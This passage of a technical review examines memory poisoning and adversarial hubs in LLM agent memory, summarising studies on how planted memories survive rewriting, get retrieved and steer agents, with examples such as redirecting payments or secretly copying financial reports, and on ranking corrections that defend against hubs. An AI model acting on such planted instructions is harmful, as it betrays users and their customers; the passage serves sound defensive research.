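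Any of these steps can move or remove a hub. Extraction changes the text, an update blends it into an existing memory, and a decision to do nothing can discard a near-copy. He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory Tax* that memory systems storing ordinary conversations often split a piece of information across several entries, mixed it with unrelated material or rephrased it, which made it harder for searches to find. A string of optimised words is more vulnerable to such changes, because its position depends on the exact tokens.

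Wang and colleagues measured what happens to such strings in stores of 2,000 memories. They used three memory systems that rewrite text (A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0) and three agents, for personal, medical and financial tasks. A plain false statement entered memory in 87% to 100% of attempts. They then tried AgentPoison, an earlier attack that attaches a string of optimised words to the statement. When a system stored text verbatim, both the string and the statement always survived. In the systems that rewrite text, both survived in 1% to 87% of attempts. Mem0 had the lowest rate for all three agents: 57% for the personal agent, 7% for the medical one and 1% for the financial one.

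The systems dropped the string as irrelevant, stored it separately from the statement or reworded it. In a separate test of their own trigger phrases, Wang and colleagues found that phrases of four or five tokens survived less often than those of three. They tested triggers rather than hubs, but the unreadable hub texts described earlier were 23 to 100 tokens long and would probably survive even less often.

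A readable text is less likely to look irrelevant, but extraction could still split up a universal hub. To lie close to Ruth's requests about invoices, trains and ink, the hub would probably have to mention all three. A system that stores one fact per memory would then turn it into three memories, each close to a single subject. If this inference is right, extraction hinders universal hubs more than topic hubs.

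### Writing and retrieval measured separately

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how writing and retrieval affect each other. The study ran four existing attacks against four memory systems, using 100 cases from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories. All four attacks hide text in outside content, such as web pages, that an agent may read.

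Tuning the attackers' texts for retrieval made their harmful content less likely to survive when the memory system wrote them to the store. The survival rate fell from 59.4% before tuning to 47.3% after. Writing also undid part of the tuning. Searches returned the original texts in 93.1% of cases when the researchers placed them directly in the store, but in 77.9% after the memory system had processed them.

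One of the four attacks comes close to making a topic hub. In *MemMorph* (2026), a language model generates likely requests for one kind of task. The attacker groups the requests' embeddings into clusters and aims the planted memories at the cluster centroids. In the main tests by Zang and colleagues, the harmful content from this attack survived being written to memory in 63.0% of cases. A memory derived from the text reached the top five results in 85.8%, in a store with 1,000 other memories. Each case concerned requests in one field, such as investment advice, so the result is evidence for topic hubs but not for universal ones.

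Rewriting does not reliably block attacks. Zang and colleagues designed an attack that tests each draft on a local copy of the whole process, from writing to use, and revises whatever fails. Across 12 combinations of agent and memory system, its content survived writing in 76.1% of cases on average and reached the top five retrieval results in 94.2%. When the target's software and models both differed from the attacker's copies, the figures were 63% to 69% and 86% to 88%, respectively.

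The attack weakened when the agent read more material at once. As the number of items in a tool's result rose from one to ten, the share of cases in which the content survived the memory-writing step fell from 75–83% to 52–61%. If Ruth's assistant reads a whole inbox in one session, a single planted email may be less likely to end up in its memory.

### Conversations that already lie near hubs

Root's thesis directly tests hubs in an agent's memory. The attacker cannot insert memories into the database and does not know what users will ask. But the attacker has the conversation history the agent has already stored, and knows what type of memory system the agent uses and how that system retrieves memories.

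The attacker selects up to k conversations from this history, choosing those closest to the database's hubs so that they displace more useful memories. Because these are ordinary conversations, a memory system is unlikely to reject them as noise, although one that merges duplicates would partly protect against repeated text.

The experiments have two stages. In Stage A, the attacker can inject vectors directly, which sets a ceiling on the attack's effectiveness. In Stage B, the attacker must use text, under the realistic assumptions. The geometry described earlier suggests a considerable gap between the stages, because an injected vector can sit at the nearly empty centre of the store, while a real conversation can at best be a natural hub on the inner side of the surrounding shell.

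Root used LongMemEval. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) explains that the LongMemEval_S version has 500 questions and hides the evidence for each in about 50 chat sessions. That study gives every question its own store, with one memory per exchange, and retrieves 15 memories. Yang and colleagues count about 500 messages in each question's chat history, so a store would hold roughly 250 memories, and an average memory would appear in 6% of result lists.

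This arrangement is better for testing recall than for testing hubs. If each history has only one question, nobody can count how many unrelated questions retrieve the same memory. A test for hubs has to pool the histories or add more questions for each.

According to the thesis's abstract, the attack effectively reduces an agent's overall performance and requires little information about the agent. The abstract gives no figures, so it is evidence that the effect exists but not of its size. Root also argues that accuracy alone is an ambiguous measure. One likely reason is that an agent can answer wrongly even when the search has returned the right memory.

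An outsider would have difficulty getting the required history. Someone who emails Ruth knows only their own exchanges with her, which may be too few to show where the hubs in her store are.

### A counterpart for every memory

Piehl and colleagues also assume an attacker who has seen past conversations but does not know future questions. They tested Mem0 and A-Mem on LoCoMo, another benchmark of long conversations, with the small language model Llama 3.2 3B and ten retrieved memories per question. For every genuine memory, the attacker plants one altered version with a similar embedding. The table shows how four of the eight types of alteration changed the F1 score, which measures word overlap between an answer and the correct answer.

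| Planted counterpart | Mem0 | A-Mem |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that no information on the subject exists | −72.9% | −13.9% |
| Forceful instruction to deny any knowledge | −71.5% | −27.1% |
| Contradiction of the original fact | −50.1% | −10.1% |
| Original words in random order | −38.4% | −6.3% |

With two counterparts per memory instead of one, the score on Mem0 fell by up to 87.6%.

This attack places a counterpart near each existing memory instead of making one hub, so each counterpart needs to appear only when its original would. Piehl and colleagues tested three types of counterpart on Mem0, and at least one planted memory reached the top ten for 98.2% to 99.8% of questions. But with one counterpart for each genuine memory, half of the store is planted. Ten memories drawn at random from it would include a planted one 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.5¹⁰), so the high retrieval rate does not require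 any hubs.

The shuffled sentences contain no false claims, yet they lowered the score on Mem0 by more than a third. This is consistent with Root's idea that planted text can do harm by displacing useful memories. Displacement may not be the only cause, because Mem0 can also change or delete genuine memories when similar text arrives.

Piehl and colleagues suggest this is one reason Mem0 was harmed more than A-Mem. They also point to Mem0's flat list of memories and A-Mem's more structured notes. They did not test these explanations separately, and the two systems also used different embedding models.

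The attack is weaker when the attacker cannot talk to the agent. When Zang and colleagues delivered texts of this type through outside content, the harmful part survived being written to memory in only 38.0% of cases. A memory derived from the text reached the top five retrieval results in 71.2%.

### Which memory designs are exposed

A hub has an advantage only when the agent retrieves memories by their similarity to the request. Pulipaka and colleagues compare this design with two others. In one, a separate language model selects the relevant memories. In the other, every stored memory goes into the context; they cite ChatGPT as an example. Any planted memory then reaches the agent in every session, whether or not it is a hub.

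Dash and colleagues tested two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw. Hermes loads its persistent memory at the start of each session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when it calls a search tool. An attacker who targets Hermes therefore has to get a memory written, but that memory does not need to be a hub.

Yang and colleagues put the same malicious text through five memory systems. The table shows the share of runs in which each system stored some version of it, and the share of later sessions in which the system retrieved it.

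| System | What it keeps | Stored | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | Linked notes | 98.9% | 89.8% |
| Memora | Facts linked to original episodes | 97.9% | 86.2% |
| Letta | Several levels, one of them always in context | 98.9% | 64.9% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% |
| Graphiti | A graph of entities and their relations | 98.4% | 33.4% |

Mem0 and Graphiti limited retrieval at different steps. Mem0 often failed to store the text, but when it did store it, it seems to have retrieved it in most later sessions. Graphiti nearly always stored the text, but its searches return facts about relations instead of the original episodes. In one banking task the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the text word for word, but the facts it returned didn't include it. A hub text could lose its advantage in such a graph because the system doesn't search the text's own embedding.

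These texts were not hubs, and they entered in the first session, when the store was empty, so part of their success came from a lack of competition. When Yang and colleagues first filled the stores with about 50 ordinary chat sessions, the systems retrieved the texts in between 5.3% (Graphiti) and 44.2% (Memora) of later sessions. Letta's retrieval rate fell from 55.7% to 7.9% on the same kind of task sequence, possibly because the earlier memories affected what the system promoted to the memory level that is always in context.

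Some systems combine embeddings with keywords. MemoryOS, which *InjecMEM* attacks, sorts past exchanges into groups by topic. It scores the match between an exchange or request x and a group g as

λ × cosine similarity of x and g's summary + (1 − λ) × keyword overlap,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. A search first selects the best groups and then the best exchanges within them. A string of random words with a central embedding would gain little from the keyword term. The attack instead uses ordinary vocabulary from across a broad subject such as health, which moves the text towards the centre of the subject and also matches many keywords. MemoryOS stores the agent's reply together with the attacker's message, so the attacker controls only part of the text behind the embedding.

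The attack's highest retrieval success on MemoryOS was only 35.4%, but the attacker did not know the embedding model. A central text might also join several groups, since MemoryOS adds an exchange to every group it matches closely enough.

A hub loses some of its influence in systems that favour recent memories. Zang and colleagues tested a planted memory after 100 further sessions in a system that gives older memories less weight. The planted memory changed the agent's behaviour in 57% to 66% of cases when the new memories were unrelated, and in 49% to 59% when they concerned the same subject, compared with 67% to 73% without the weighting. Importance scores may offer less protection if a language model assigns them from the text. One of the attacks Dash and colleagues tested succeeded because the agent treated repetition as a sign of importance.

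Shared stores are easier for an attacker to write to. Wang and colleagues cite Claude Tag, an assistant in the workplace chat service Slack, where one agent serves a whole channel and builds a shared memory. Any member, or anyone with a stolen account, can add text that later affects the others. Members can also read much of the conversation history, so an attacker there is more likely to have the knowledge that Root and Piehl and colleagues assume than one targeting Ruth's private store.

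The protection from rewriting may also shrink if developers start storing raw text to improve accuracy, since raw text preserves an attacker's exact wording. He and colleagues compared 11 memory systems with plain retrieval from the unprocessed history. On LongMemEval with GPT-5.6 Luna, plain retrieval in two rounds answered 90% of questions correctly, while the memory systems answered 63% to 84%.

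### What a small store changes

How a small memory store affects a single hub is largely a matter of inference. Five items make up 1% of a store of 500 memories. If the agent retrieves five memories at a time, five planted ones could in principle fill every result list. Near-identical copies would be the easiest to place at the same central position, but a system that merges duplicates might reduce them to one. The attacker would then need five texts that differ in content but still lie near the centre.

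A central item also competes with fewer memories in a small store. Zang and colleagues varied the number of genuine memories from 100 to 3,000. In the setting where size mattered most, a planted memory reached the top five in 99% of cases with the smallest store and 77% with the largest. The decline is modest for a 30-fold increase, but the planted memories targeted the same field as the test requests. A universal hub would have to outrank the closest memories on every subject, so its success rate would probably fall faster as the store grew.

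A hub is less of an advantage to an attacker in a very small store. If each search returns k of the store's N memories, an average memory appears in k/N of result lists and a perfect hub appears in all of them, so the hub appears at most N/k times as often. That limit is less than 7 in Ruth's store of 20 memories with k = 3, and 100 in a store of 500 with k = 5. If a store has no more than k memories, every search returns all of them and a hub has no advantage. A hub is likely to be most useful to an attacker in stores of intermediate size, where an ordinary planted memory would rarely appear but a central one might still outrank most of the others.

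## Whether retrieval changes the agent's behaviour, and for how long

The fourth premise is that a retrieved item changes what the agent says or does, and that the effect lasts across sessions. A planted item can degrade the agent's work by displacing useful memories from the results. For example, if a planted note displaces the memory of how Ruth's assistant last chased an unpaid invoice, the assistant writes a poorer reminder. The item's text can also steer the agent towards the attacker's goal. If the note says that payments now go to a different account, the assistant may send Ruth's customers the attacker's bank details.

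To degrade an agent's performance, adversarial items must fill many of the k places in a result list, because each item can displace at most one memory per list. A single item may be enough to steer the agent, but only if the agent acts on its text.

### Degradation

Li and colleagues planted Black-Hole vectors in the database of LongRAG, a system that answers questions from retrieved passages, to measure how much its answers degraded. They compared its F1 scores before and after on three sets of questions, most of which require facts from more than one passage.

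| Question set | F1 before | F1 after | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 51.8 | 37.0 | 29% |
| 2WikiMQA | 44.5 | 33.3 | 25% |
| MuSiQue | 23.2 | 7.5 | 68% |

Reranking more candidates improved the system's answers when the database was clean, but the attack still succeeded for more than 80% of questions even with the most candidates the researchers tried.

This test connects planted hubs to a language model's answers, but it used a document collection and an attacker who could write vectors directly. F1 measures only how closely the answers match the correct ones, so a low score could mean that the model repeated the planted text or that it lacked the facts it needed.

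The evidence from agent memory supports the same conclusion, including Root's thesis and the shuffled sentences that lowered Mem0's score. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues planted text meant to steer the agent, and after each long sequence of tasks they asked a question about the user's earlier conversations. The planted text lowered accuracy on these questions with A-Mem, Graphiti and Mem0, but had no significant effect with Letta or Memora. The agents' performance on the tasks largely held up, so a user who judged the assistant by its daily work might not notice the drop in accuracy.

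### From retrieval to action

If a planted text can affect later sessions only through memory, its reach is the product of two rates:

share of later tasks affected = share in which the system retrieves the text × share of those in which the agent acts on it.

Yang and colleagues measured whether retrieval changes the agent's behaviour and how long the change lasts. In the main experiment, an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna read the planted text in its first session and then carried out further tasks in the same field, such as banking or travel. The researchers also had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, revise the text over several rounds using feedback from trial runs. The table gives the result for the original text first and the revised text second.

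| System | Agent acted on the text when retrieved | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 23.4% / 47.1% | 21.0% / 44.0% |
| Memora | 23.7% / 32.1% | 20.4% / 29.8% |
| Letta | 23.6% / 64.1% | 15.3% / 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 13.9% / 29.3% | 7.9% / 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 23.2% / 30.4% | 7.8% / 9.3% |

Agents ignored the original version of the planted memory in at least three quarters of the sessions in which they received it. Revision helped the attack mainly by making the text more persuasive. On A-Mem, it raised retrieval only from 89.8% to 93.4% of later tasks, but it doubled the share of retrievals that the agent acted on. Chen and colleagues' planted documents also changed the answers to far fewer questions than they were retrieved for.

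A hub increases how often the system retrieves a text, but not how likely the agent is to act on it once retrieved. If an attacker could turn the original text into a perfect hub, retrieved in every later session, and the agent remained as likely to act on it after each retrieval, the share of affected tasks on Graphiti would rise from 7.8% to 23.2%. On A-Mem it would rise only from 21.0% to 23.4%, because the system already retrieved the text for most tasks.

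An attacker has more to gain from a hub when the memory store is fuller. When about 50 ordinary chat sessions came before the tasks, the planted text affected 4.7% of later tasks on A-Mem and 5.3% on Memora. A perfect hub would raise both figures to about 12%. That estimate is optimistic for the attacker, since an agent would probably act less often on a text it also received during unrelated tasks.

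MPBench, Dash and colleagues' benchmark of 3,240 cases, tests whether a planted memory affects the agent's behaviour in a new session. The user asks about a related subject, and a judge model checks whether the agent's response reflects the attacker's instruction. Among attempts that successfully stored a memory, the response did so in 17.4% of cases on OpenClaw and 64.7% on Hermes. Multiplying each attack type's write rate by its behaviour rate, then averaging across types, gives an end-to-end success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes.

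Both agents ran the same language model, so much of the difference probably arises because Hermes loads its memory in every session without a search. The Hermes results are therefore a rough guide to how much an item that the agent always receives could affect its responses, at least for requests on a related subject. On Hermes, stored commands changed 86% to 93% of responses, while false facts changed 42% and false records of past successes changed 35%.

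Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) report a similarly high rate in *MemPoison*, a benchmark of 1,227 cases that is separate from Wang and colleagues' trigger-phrase attack of the same name. Ten language models gave the attacker's answer in 62.6% of cases on average, ranging from 54.7% for GPT-4o to 66.9% for GPT-5. With no planted memory, they answered correctly 94.4% of the time.

The benchmark also gives good evidence that the planted memories caused the wrong answers. When Gao and colleagues removed the planted records from the retrieved memories and repeated the query, 89% to 96% of the corrupted answers became correct. But they wrote each query to draw on the planted memory, and their system ranks memories by word overlap with the query rather than by embeddings, so the benchmark cannot test an embedding hub.

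*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) exploits an agent's tendency to repeat what worked before. The attacker puts invented records of successful tasks in an ordinary file, such as a software project's README. An agent that reads the file stores the records, retrieves them when a similar task comes up and copies the unsafe procedure they describe. The attack works without a trigger phrase, and the records stay in memory until someone removes them.

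All four studies test memory poisoning in general and show what agents do with a planted memory. None of them tests what agents do with a hub, because none places an item where unrelated queries would retrieve it.

### Whether an agent would ignore a hub

A hub document's central position may reduce its influence somewhat once it is retrieved. A text that lies between Ruth's requests about trains, ink and invoices may say little that is useful about any of them. If her assistant receives this text together with two memories that closely match the request, the assistant may reasonably ignore it. Developers can encourage this in the prompt. Gao and colleagues instructed the models to ignore any memory that did not help with the task.

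MemoryDojo offers some support for this objection. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues mixed tasks from four fields in a single sequence, while the attacker's aim belonged to only one field. With four of the five memory systems, agents sometimes pursued the aim during tasks from the other fields, but less often than in the matching field. The systems retrieved the text less often for those tasks, which a hub could correct. The larger difference was that agents were less likely to act on the text once they had it. The researchers suggest that the text seemed less relevant to the task.

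Some texts are relevant to almost any task. Ruth's assistant sends a message in most of its work, such as chasing an invoice, ordering ink or changing a booking. A false preference about whom to copy into her messages would apply to all of these tasks, as would a false claim about which source to trust or when the assistant may act without asking her. Each aim in MemoryDojo belonged to one field, so its results provide little evidence about such general instructions.

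The high rates for stored commands on Hermes make the reply plausible, but the test requests concerned the same subject as the planted memory. The crucial experiment would be to plant a general instruction at a central position, send the agent unrelated requests and count how often it followed the instruction. None of the studies described here did this.

An attacker could also write a text that does nothing until a certain kind of task arises. In one example from Gao and colleagues, a planted memory tells the agent to send a hidden copy of the month-end financial report to an outside address. Memories of this type succeeded in 76.7% of cases, compared with 45.4% for a single openly harmful record. An agent could retrieve such a memory many times without effect and still follow it when the report was due.

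A hub position would add little in this case, because a memory that mentions the month-end report is already close to a request for that report, and the search would probably find it anyway. The position is more useful when an attacker wants to influence many kinds of task or cannot guess how the user will word a request.

### How long a planted item lasts

A planted vector stays in place until someone deletes or replaces it, but its influence changes with the items around it. When Li and colleagues deleted up to half of the collection's genuine vectors, the attack became slightly stronger because fewer items near the planted vectors could be retrieved instead. Adding genuine items had the opposite effect. An operator who clears out old records without finding the planted ones may therefore help the attacker a little. Rebuilding the index does not remove the planted vectors' advantage, because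 the vectors keep their positions.

Re-embedding, in which an operator recomputes every vector from its text with a new model, replaces the planted vectors with ordinary embeddings of the accompanying text. Li and colleagues think this works but takes too many resources to do often in a large production system. It would take few resources for an agent with a few hundred memories.

If a hub is made from text, re-embedding it with the same model would produce the same vector, because that vector is the true embedding of its words. A new model would probably move a string of optimised words, since such strings rarely transfer between models, but it might move readable text less. In either case, the text would remain in the store, and the agent could still retrieve it for a matching request.

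Yang and colleagues tracked the effect on behaviour over sequences of up to 60 sessions. With A-Mem, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora, the share of affected tasks was lower beyond the thirtieth session after planting than in the first ten. With Letta it stayed at about 15%, probably because one level of Letta's memory is always in context, so a text that reaches it does not have to rank highly in later searches.

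Planted text can also produce new memories. If Ruth's assistant follows a false note and adds an outsider to an email, the memory system may store the session's record of that action as an example of normal practice. Yang and colleagues compared the store before and after the session in which the agent read the planted text, so that they could tell the original planted entries from later copies. Copies appeared in 18% to 40% of the sessions in which a system retrieved planted material, depending on the system. With the revised texts, which agents followed more often, the range was 37% to 63%.

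The copies might not be hubs themselves, because the memory system writes each one from the record of a particular task. Their embeddings therefore probably lie near those of similar tasks, not at the centre of the store. A hub that the agent obeyed several times could leave behind several ordinary false memories, perhaps one near memories about invoices and another near memories about travel. These might continue to affect the agent after someone had found and deleted the hub.

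Deletion is unreliable even without an attacker. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, cite a survey by Lin and colleagues which found that incomplete deletion leaves residual content. Their own study concerns systems that keep an outdated record and mark it as invalid. They gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question and let an agent choose between a safe and an unsafe action.

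Two of the five systems, Graphiti with default settings and Mem0 with one setting changed, returned both policies. In every scenario, both systems ranked the invalid policy above the current one, and agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. Shen and colleagues used genuine records, but a planted record would cause the same problem. If Ruth told her assistant that a note was wrong and the system only marked it as invalid, the note would keep its embedding, and a search that ignored the mark could keep returning it.

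### Whether frequent retrieval feeds on itself

Some memory systems favour frequently used items, so each retrieval of a hub could make the next one more likely. Song and Cai (2027), in *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured how unevenly a simulated agent used its memory as it moved at random through an artificial network of states. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when the agent uses every item equally and approaches 1 when a single item accounts for nearly all use.

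In one type of network, the coefficient was 0.350 without retrieval and 0.633 with retrieval that favoured frequently used items. The ratio between the most used item and the median item rose from about 5 to 38. Retrieval without this preference still produced 92% to 94% of the concentration, a coefficient of about 0.58 to 0.60, so most of the increase did not come from favouring frequently used items. Returning only a few items per search was apparently enough to concentrate use.

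This experiment had no attacker, and no language model chose the agent's moves. It shows that the search itself can produce uneven use, but not that an adversarial hub would grow stronger over time. A study could test that by planting a hub in a system that rewards frequent use and comparing the hub's k-occurrence early and late in the agent's operation.

Concentrated retrieval might still signal that a memory store is about to fail. Agents that keep rewriting their own memories sometimes become less accurate even without an attacker. In *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026) looked for signs that appear before this decline. They analysed 805 saved copies of memory stores from 13 methods and chose 14 statistics in advance, including the Gini coefficient of how often test queries retrieved each item.

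In the main analysis, none of the 14 statistics reliably changed before accuracy fell, but the data were limited to at most 18 usable series per statistic. A second analysis measured from the first checkpoint after peak accuracy. Retrieval became more concentrated 92 to 100 tasks before that checkpoint, but only 9 to 13 series allowed the comparison. The number of stored items also changed a median of 50 tasks before it, so some of the apparent warnings might only reflect the store's growth.

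Gupta and colleagues then ran agents for 5,000 tasks, but they had no retrieval measurements for this test. The one clear failure happened because an agent put its entire memory into every prompt, and the memory outgrew the model's input limit of 272,000 tokens. It is therefore still unknown whether concentrated retrieval predicts failure, and the study does not address whether an attacker's hub could cause one.

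### Incidents outside the laboratory

Memory poisoning also occurs outside benchmarks. Dash and colleagues cite cases involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications. Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 report in which Microsoft's security researchers use the term "AI recommendation poisoning" for the manipulation of AI memory for profit. A planted recommendation only needs to appear when the user asks about that kind of product, so it can succeed without being a hub.

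Work on adversarial hubs also cites two demonstrations against office assistants, one on Microsoft 365 Copilot and one, called GeminiJack, on Google's Gemini Enterprise. Both relied on planted documents, but neither showed that a document was a hub, so there is no confirmed case of an adversarial hub in a working agent's memory. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has occurred. To identify a hub, an investigator would have to count how often the search returned the planted document for unrelated requests, and an ordinary incident report has little reason to include that count.

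## Defences that change the ranking

The fifth premise is that defences do not stop a hub without unacceptable drawbacks. Some defences scan the store for hubs, like that of Habler and colleagues, or refuse them at entry, like that of Pathak and Sharma. Others leave the planted item in the store and change what a search returns. Mistaking a useful memory for a hub then does less harm, because the agent misses that memory for one request instead of losing it for good.

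Most ways of correcting the ranking are older than the attacks. Researchers developed them to stop natural hubs from crowding out better results, and only later tried them against adversarial hubs.

### Subtracting an item's average similarity

A universal hub scores well on almost every query, so a high score on one query says little about its relevance. A simple correction subtracts the item's average similarity to N probe queries b₁, …, b_N:

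corrected score(q, y) = cos(q, y) − (1/N) Σᵢ cos(bᵢ, y)

Suppose Ruth asks about an overdue invoice, and the probe queries are a sample of her past requests.

| Item | Similarity to the request | Average similarity to probe queries | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal hub | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Relevant memory | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Topic hub for invoices | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

The correction puts the relevant memory ahead of the universal hub, but the topic hub stays first, and its lead over the relevant memory grows from 0.08 to 0.11. Few of the probe queries concern invoices, so the topic hub's average is as low as that of a genuine memory about invoices. Using only probe queries about invoices would raise the topic hub's average, but also the relevant memory's.

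The correction also lowers the rank of useful natural hubs. If the memory of Ruth's name and business has a similarity of 0.60 to the request and an average similarity of 0.57, its corrected score is 0.03, lower than the universal hub's. A system could avoid this by keeping such memories permanently in the context instead of searching for them.

### Corrections that use only the stored items

Centring subtracts the average stored vector c from every vector, including the query, and rescales the result to length 1:

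y′ = (y − c) / ‖y − c‖

Before the rescaling, this is almost the same correction as above, with the stored items in place of the probe queries:

(q − c) · (y − c) = q · y − c · y + a term that is the same for every item

The subtracted term c · y is the item's average dot product with everything in the store.

Z-score normalisation, in the form common in research on hubs, subtracts the average of each vector's own coordinates from every coordinate and divides the result by their standard deviation.

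Local scaling compares a distance with how close each of the two points is to its own neighbours:

d′(x, y) = d(x, y)² / (σₓ σ_y)

Here σ is a point's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. A central item has a small σ, which increases its scaled distance to every query, but this may not be enough against a vector planted at the exact centre. In a Gaussian cloud of 10,000 points in 768 dimensions, with k = 10, a rough calculation puts the squared distance from a typical point at 768 to the centre and about 1,260 to its nearest genuine neighbour. Dividing by σ_y turns these into about 30 and 35, so the gap narrows but the centre still ranks ahead of the genuine neighbour.

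Mutual proximity asks whether two points are close from both points of view. Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2022), in *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks*, compute it as the share of all n points that are farther from x than y is and also farther from y than x is:

MP(x, y) = |{j : d(x, j) > d(x, y)} ∩ {j : d(y, j) > d(y, x)}| / n

A hub may be the nearest item to x, but x is one of many points at a similar distance from the hub. Perhaps half of all points are farther from the hub than x is, which limits the value to about 0.5. If two points are each among the other's closest points, their value is near 1.

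### Corrections that use probe queries

*Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* brings several earlier methods into one framework. The inverted softmax divides an item's score by its total score over the probe queries:

exp(β cos(q, y)) / Σᵢ exp(β cos(bᵢ, y))

The constant β controls how strongly the closest probe queries count. Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), which came from research on translating words, uses only near neighbours:

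2 cos(q, y) − r(q) − r(y)

Here r(q) is the query's average similarity to its K closest items, and r(y) is the item's average similarity to its K closest probe queries. r(q) is the same for every item, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval*, subtract α times r(y) from the ordinary similarity. With α = ½, their method gives the same ranking as CSLS. The correction for each item is a fixed number, so a system can store it as one extra coordinate of the item's vector and search the corrected scores with an ordinary vector index. In their tests, this was more than 100 times faster than comparing every query with every item, and it lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

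These corrections often improve ordinary searches. When Chowdhury and colleagues applied one to CLIP searches for images by caption, the share of captions for which the right image came first rose from 30.4% to 37.5%. The number of captions for which the most popular image came first fell from 162 to 48. *Unified Multi-Dataset Training for TBPS* (2026), on finding photographs of people from descriptions, still uses the method. *Balance Act* (2023) supplements the sample of queries with a sample of items from the training data that are of the same kind as those in the store.

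If the probe queries cover the store poorly, the older methods can give worse search results than no correction. The querybank paper therefore applies its own version, the dynamic inverted softmax, only when the top-ranked item has appeared in the results of at least one probe query.

Developers can also reduce hubs while training the embedding model. In *NeighborRetr*, Lin, Wang and colleagues argue that corrections made at search time depend too much on knowing the queries in advance. They use an item's similarity minus its average similarity as a training signal, which draws relevant hubs closer to a query and pushes irrelevant ones away. They did not test this method against an attacker, who could still calculate the centre of the queries in the new model.

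### Mutual proximity in a music recommender

Hoedt and colleagues tested mutual proximity on 5,000 songs from a music site. The recommender listed each song's five nearest neighbours, and a song counted as a hub if it appeared in at least 25 lists. The attack turned 44.1% of the songs into hubs by adding faint noise to their recordings.

An attack with full knowledge of the mutual proximity defence succeeded for 0.4% to 2.5% of songs, or 5.7% without the penalty on loud noise. The defence also improved ordinary recommendations, reducing the share of songs that the system never recommended from 33.3% to 8.2%.

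This is good evidence that a correction can withstand an attacker who knows about it, but the hubs were weak. The threshold was 25 lists, only 0.5% of the collection, and the attack imitated natural hubs instead of aiming at the empty centre. The system also described songs with older audio statistics rather than a neural embedding model.

### Probe queries against universal and topic hubs

Zhang and colleagues tested the dynamic inverted softmax on their image hubs, with ImageBind as the embedding model. The table shows the result without the correction, then with it.

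| Hub | Captions counted | Ranked first | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | All | 85.1% / 0.0% | 99.0% / 12.2% |
| Topic, by word | Those with the word | 28.6% / 22.9% | 61.7% / 53.6% |
| Topic, by cluster | Those in the cluster | 100% / 95.3% | 100% / 99.0% |

The universal hub fell from a median rank of 1 to about 700, and the right image came first about as often as before the attack. The topic hubs survived the correction because most probe queries are about something else, as in the invoice example. The correction did make these hubs less visible outside their topics. The share of all captions for which they reached the top ten fell from 18.4% to 7.6%. This limits the damage but also makes such a hub harder to notice.

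The universal hub's remaining 12.2% probably comes from the rule about when to apply the correction. Before the defence, another image came first for about 15% of captions. If no probe query had retrieved that image, the system left the ranking unchanged and the hub stayed just below it. The hub's top-five rate of 11.5% fits this explanation, because it means the hub was usually either near the top or far down the list.

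The faster method by Chowdhury and colleagues did less well, with the universal hub still ranking first for 3.3% of captions and reaching the top ten for 45.2%. A likely reason is that a relevant image is very close to a few probe queries, while a universal hub is moderately close to all of them. Averaging over only the closest probe queries therefore penalises the relevant image almost as much as the hub.

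Zhang and colleagues did not design their hubs to evade the correction, so an attacker who did might achieve more. They also point out that a large service might need millions of probe queries and would have to recalculate its corrections whenever someone added an item. If it recalculated them only periodically, a new hub would go uncorrected until the next update.

Computation is a smaller problem for an agent's memory. With 500 memories and 200 past requests, the system would calculate 100,000 similarities once and another 200 for each new memory, so it could correct every memory as it is written. It also has the user's real requests, which most attackers would have to guess. Limited coverage is a bigger problem, because a new user has few past requests, and the first request on a new subject may resemble none of them. None of these tests used an agent's memory.

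### Three corrections against the Black-Hole Attack

Li and colleagues tried three corrections on Contriever embeddings with vectors planted at cluster centroids. One of them, noHub, computes new positions for all the vectors, spreads them evenly over a sphere, and is designed to keep near neighbours together.

| Correction | HotpotQA: occupancy / recall | MS MARCO: occupancy / recall | Natural Questions: occupancy / recall |
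|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% / – | 54.9% / – | 52.9% / – |
| Z-score | 83.1% / 85.8% | 65.4% / 89.7% | 68.7% / 87.5% |
| Centring | 1.7% / 58.7% | 12.3% / 76.7% | 10.0% / 66.8% |
| noHub | 0.7% / 5.5% | 13.9% / 11.4% | 47.3% / 10.4% |

Recall here appears to be the share of the original top ten that the corrected search still returns from a clean store. It can hardly refer to the attacked store, because if planted vectors fill 83% of the places, 86% of the genuine results cannot fit in the rest. This measure counts any departure from the original top ten as a loss, even an improvement. The figures for centring may therefore exaggerate the harm to users, and a test with known correct answers would show whether they do.

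Z-score normalisation made the attack slightly stronger. In its usual form, it removes one fixed direction, in which all coordinates are equal, but the embeddings may share a different direction. It then rescales each embedding, which does not affect cosine similarity.

Centring removes the direction that all the vectors share. Suppose this direction accounts for 36% of every vector's squared length, which would produce the average lead of 0.24 that Li and colleagues measured for Contriever. Suppose also that a cluster's own direction accounts for a quarter of the rest. A vector planted at the cluster's centroid then has a cosine of 0.72 with a typical query there, compared with 0.71 for a genuine neighbour. After centring, the neighbour leads by 0.55 to 0.50. The planted vector's score falls further because that vector consists only of the shared direction and the cluster's own.

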